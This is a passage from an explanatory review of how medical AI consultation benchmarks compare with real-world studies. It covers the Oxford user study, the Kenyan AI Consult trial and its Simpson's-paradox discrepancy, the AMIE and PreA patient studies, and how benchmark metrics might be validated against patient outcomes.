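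In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations. When they didn't, it was often because users had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, users gave incomplete information at the start of 16 and added more later in only seven of those. Even when a model named the right condition, many users left it out of their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

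Bean and colleagues then checked whether medical exam questions would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

They also replaced the participants with simulated ones, played by GPT-4o. These named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated users also behaved too uniformly, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. The scenarios in which they named relevant conditions more often were not the ones in which real users did.

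This is a serious problem for consultation benchmarks, since nearly all of them use simulated patients. But the simulator in this study had a short, simple prompt. TeleMedBench's patients have questions and worries based largely on real consultations, so they may be more realistic, although that also needs testing with people. The Oxford participants weren't ill either, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better than someone who has only read about it, or worse if frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Even so, the study shows that evaluators can't assume people using a model will get the medical information it is able to provide.

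### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that followed patients after they left the clinic. The trial took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to the private network Penda Health. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without an AI tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

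The tool, AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o. It reads what the officer types into the medical record and responds with suggestions and a green, yellow or red signal, which the officer can ignore. It doesn't talk to patients, so it isn't a consultation system, but the trial is relevant here because it measured both the quality of the records and what happened to the patients.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and pairs of Kenyan family doctors decided which events counted as failures. Experts also reviewed the records of 2,000 visits.

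An odds ratio above 1 means that the result was more likely with the tool:

| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Note comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| **Treatment failure within 14 days** | **0.77** | **0.55 to 1.08** |
| Antibiotics used correctly | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
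| Malaria drugs prescribed incorrectly | 0.76 | 0.17 to 3.43 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Blood pressure treatment started | 0.68 | 0.37 to 1.23 |
| Acute malnutrition diagnosed in a child | 0.91 | 0.50 to 1.64 |
| Malnourished child referred to a nutritionist | 1.14 | 0.61 to 2.13 |
| Patient identified as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.98 |

The first three results are large. If experts would have approved half of the diagnoses made without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.74 means they would approve about 64% of those made with it. But treatment failure didn't differ significantly, and neither did prescribing or the management of high blood pressure and malnutrition. Officers without the tool identified more people as at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool helped officers recognise that some such patients already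 had the disease.

The experts judged the diagnoses from the notes, so a wrong diagnosis could still look appropriate if the history was detailed. Officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record. Better ratings may therefore reflect better diagnoses, better explanations of the same diagnoses or both.

Good advice could also affect care only if the officer followed it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed another 57.3%. The experts considered the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

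GPT-4o had scored well above doctors who wrote replies without AI on HealthBench. But that benchmark scores the model's own reply, and in the Kenyan clinics the model's advice could help only if an officer used it.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with the AI tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77).

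The two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at a clinic like Zimmerman, for example because its patients are sicker, the AI group will look worse even if the tool helps. These invented figures show how:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
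| Clinic with sicker patients | 10 of 250 failed (4.0%) | 24 of 750 failed (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 750 failed (1.2%) | 2 of 250 failed (0.8%) |
| **Both clinics** | **19 of 1,000 failed (1.9%)** | **26 of 1,000 failed (2.6%)** |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, which can also distort comparisons between hospital departments. A few busy officers with unusually high failure rates could have a similar effect. The published article doesn't list the failures at each clinic, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

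The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. It is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. There were only 196 failures, and the team had planned the trial to detect a halving of the rate, from 2% to 1%. On similar assumptions, detecting a drop from 2% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients. Deaths and hospital stays were rarer still, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. Judging by simulations, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in these outcomes.

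The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, so it isn't proof that better records don't help patients. It does show that experts' ratings of records can improve greatly without a measurable improvement in patients' health.

### The earlier study in the same clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of a nearly identical version of the tool, carried out at Penda a few months earlier. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The study covered 39,849 visits, and 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

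When called about a week later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

The doctors' ratings were also noisy. When two of them rated the same record, their kappa for whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a larger improvement than the doctors' ratings showed. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians had been writing notes for one language model to check, and another then graded them.

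The study also shows that results depend heavily on how a clinic introduces a tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then started coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved, and the reduction grew to 13%. The team also improved the tool's prompts and speed, but the clinics kept GPT-4o as the standard model, so its benchmark score would have been the same in both periods. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain its weaker results.

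A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who didn't have access to the tool. The tool had been running in the background for comparison and had raised several red alerts, but nobody in the clinic could see them.

### Patients who talked to an AI before seeing a doctor

In two 2026 studies, real patients talked to an AI system. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy et al., 2026) tested AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred patients with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointments, while a doctor watched in case the conversation became unsafe. Eight weeks later, other doctors established the final diagnoses from the patients' records.

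AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was in the top three for 75% of them and first for 56%. Doctors who didn't know the source of each list rated AMIE's about as highly as those of the clinicians who saw the patients. AMIE's treatment plans seemed similarly safe and appropriate, but the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

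In earlier studies with actors as patients, AMIE scored higher than primary care doctors on diagnosis and treatment. The Boston results differ partly because doctors in the earlier studies could only type, while the Boston clinicians could examine patients, read their medical records and see AMIE's conversation. Real patients also rated the conversations lower than actors had, especially on trust. The simulations correctly predicted that AMIE could take a good history and suggest sensible diagnoses, but they predicted poorly how it would compare with doctors working normally.

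The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. Those diagnoses depended on clinical judgement, and many of the clinicians had seen AMIE's suggestions first. The safety evidence is also limited. The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, but if 3% of conversations were dangerous enough to stop, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 100. The clinic had also sent emergencies elsewhere beforehand, so the study can't show how AMIE would handle the man with chest pain.

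*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the other study, a randomised trial in China. It tested PreA, a chatbot that takes a patient's history and writes a report for a specialist, with 2,069 patients in 24 disciplines at two hospitals. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor. Specialists rated PreA's reports much higher than the usual ones, although those contained only the patient's age and sex.

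The patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so PreA saved the doctors' time but not the patients'. The team detected no change in the doctors' notes on history, diagnosis, tests or treatment. That is reassuring for anyone worried that doctors will copy the AI, but it also gives no sign that the doctors made better decisions. None of the main outcomes measured patients' health.

Before their trial, Tao and colleagues used a simulation to choose between two versions of PreA, one designed with patients and staff and the other given extra training on local medical conversations. The first did better in the simulation, so only that version went into the trial. The trial can't show whether it was also the better version for real patients, because they never used the other.

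### The benchmark makers' reply

Benchmark makers can answer that a rule against untested scores would leave hospitals with almost no evidence about current systems. The Oxford team collected its data in 2024 and published in February 2026. The Kenyan trial ended in July 2025 and appeared in June 2026, when GPT-4o was well out of date. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark". The AMIE team switched to a faster version of the underlying model during its study, after 50 conversations. TeleMedBench, by contrast, already has results for GPT-6 models.

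Alaa and colleagues partly agree. They accept that few researchers can put a model into a working health system, and that benchmarks remain the easiest way to compare new models.

Some benchmark makers have responded by making their tests more like practice. In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) accept that exam scores don't predict diagnostic skill with real patients. They cite a review of 39 benchmarks in which models scored up to 90% on knowledge questions but about 45% on practice-based diagnosis. Their benchmark uses hospital records, published case reports and synthetic cases, and a model trained on real chatbot users' messages generates the patient's replies. It can also detect when a system asks only about the first diagnosis it guessed.

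More realistic evaluations still need validation. Chouayfati and colleagues excluded hospital records of patients who arrived by ambulance or were in severe pain, because these patients couldn't plausibly use a chatbot instead. That makes sense for someone who is unconscious, but a man with chest pain can still type to a chatbot, even though he should arrive by ambulance.

Benchmarks are most convincing when they rule systems out. We don't need a trial to know that a system isn't ready if it tells a simulated patient with a heart attack to wait until tomorrow. Simulation is also the only safe way to find such errors. Even a careful study of real patients can easily exclude emergencies, as the Boston study did.

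A low total score is a weaker reason to reject a system than a specific dangerous error. A hospital that kept only the top five models on MedQA would have rejected Llama 3, which did best of the seven models on real cases. A model can also score low because of how it formats its answers or because of a fault in the testing software, as may have happened to Claude in CSEDB, so someone should read the failed answers before the hospital rejects a system.

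### Linking metrics to outcomes

A trial of one system can show whether that system helps, but not whether a higher benchmark score means better care. Testing that requires several systems with different scores, all used with similar patients. If the true correlation between scores and outcomes were 0.5, a study would need about 30 systems to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and few hospitals could run that many.

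Scoring real consultations would be more practical. Researchers could apply the benchmark's metrics to thousands of conversations and see whether patients with, say, more complete histories had fewer missed diagnoses. They would have to adjust for how sick patients were, because sicker patients tend to need longer conversations. A stronger design would randomly assign patients to two versions of the same system, one of which asks more of the questions on the benchmark's list. If that version scored higher but missed just as many diagnoses, the metric would be a poor guide to care.

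The researchers would also need to choose the metrics in advance, because with 22 metrics, as in MedConsultBench, one will often seem to predict outcomes by chance. They would need to record each change of model and assign patients separately within each clinic, so that no single clinic could dominate either group. Doctors would need to judge diagnoses against later tests, as Brodeur and colleagues did where they could, and someone else could grade the notes.

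Unreliable ratings would make any link harder to see:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome)

If the score's reliability is 0.25, roughly the level of agreement between the doctors in the earlier Penda study, a true correlation of 0.4 between the score and the outcome will appear as 0.2, even if the outcome is measured perfectly.

Outcomes can mislead too. In the same study, 7.9% of patients who got an inappropriate drug went elsewhere for more care, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think some patients were satisfied because they had received the medicine they wanted. Counting fewer outside visits as a success would have made inappropriate prescribing look like better care. Missed diagnoses, unplanned hospital stays and deaths are better measures, but they are rare and may take longer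 than 14 days to appear.

Within a year of publication, Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the expert ratings, patient outcomes and tool's advice for the 2,000 visits they reviewed in depth. Researchers could then test whether patients with better-rated notes had better outcomes. At the trial's overall failure rate, only about 42 of those visits would have ended in treatment failure, which is enough to detect a strong link but not a weak one.
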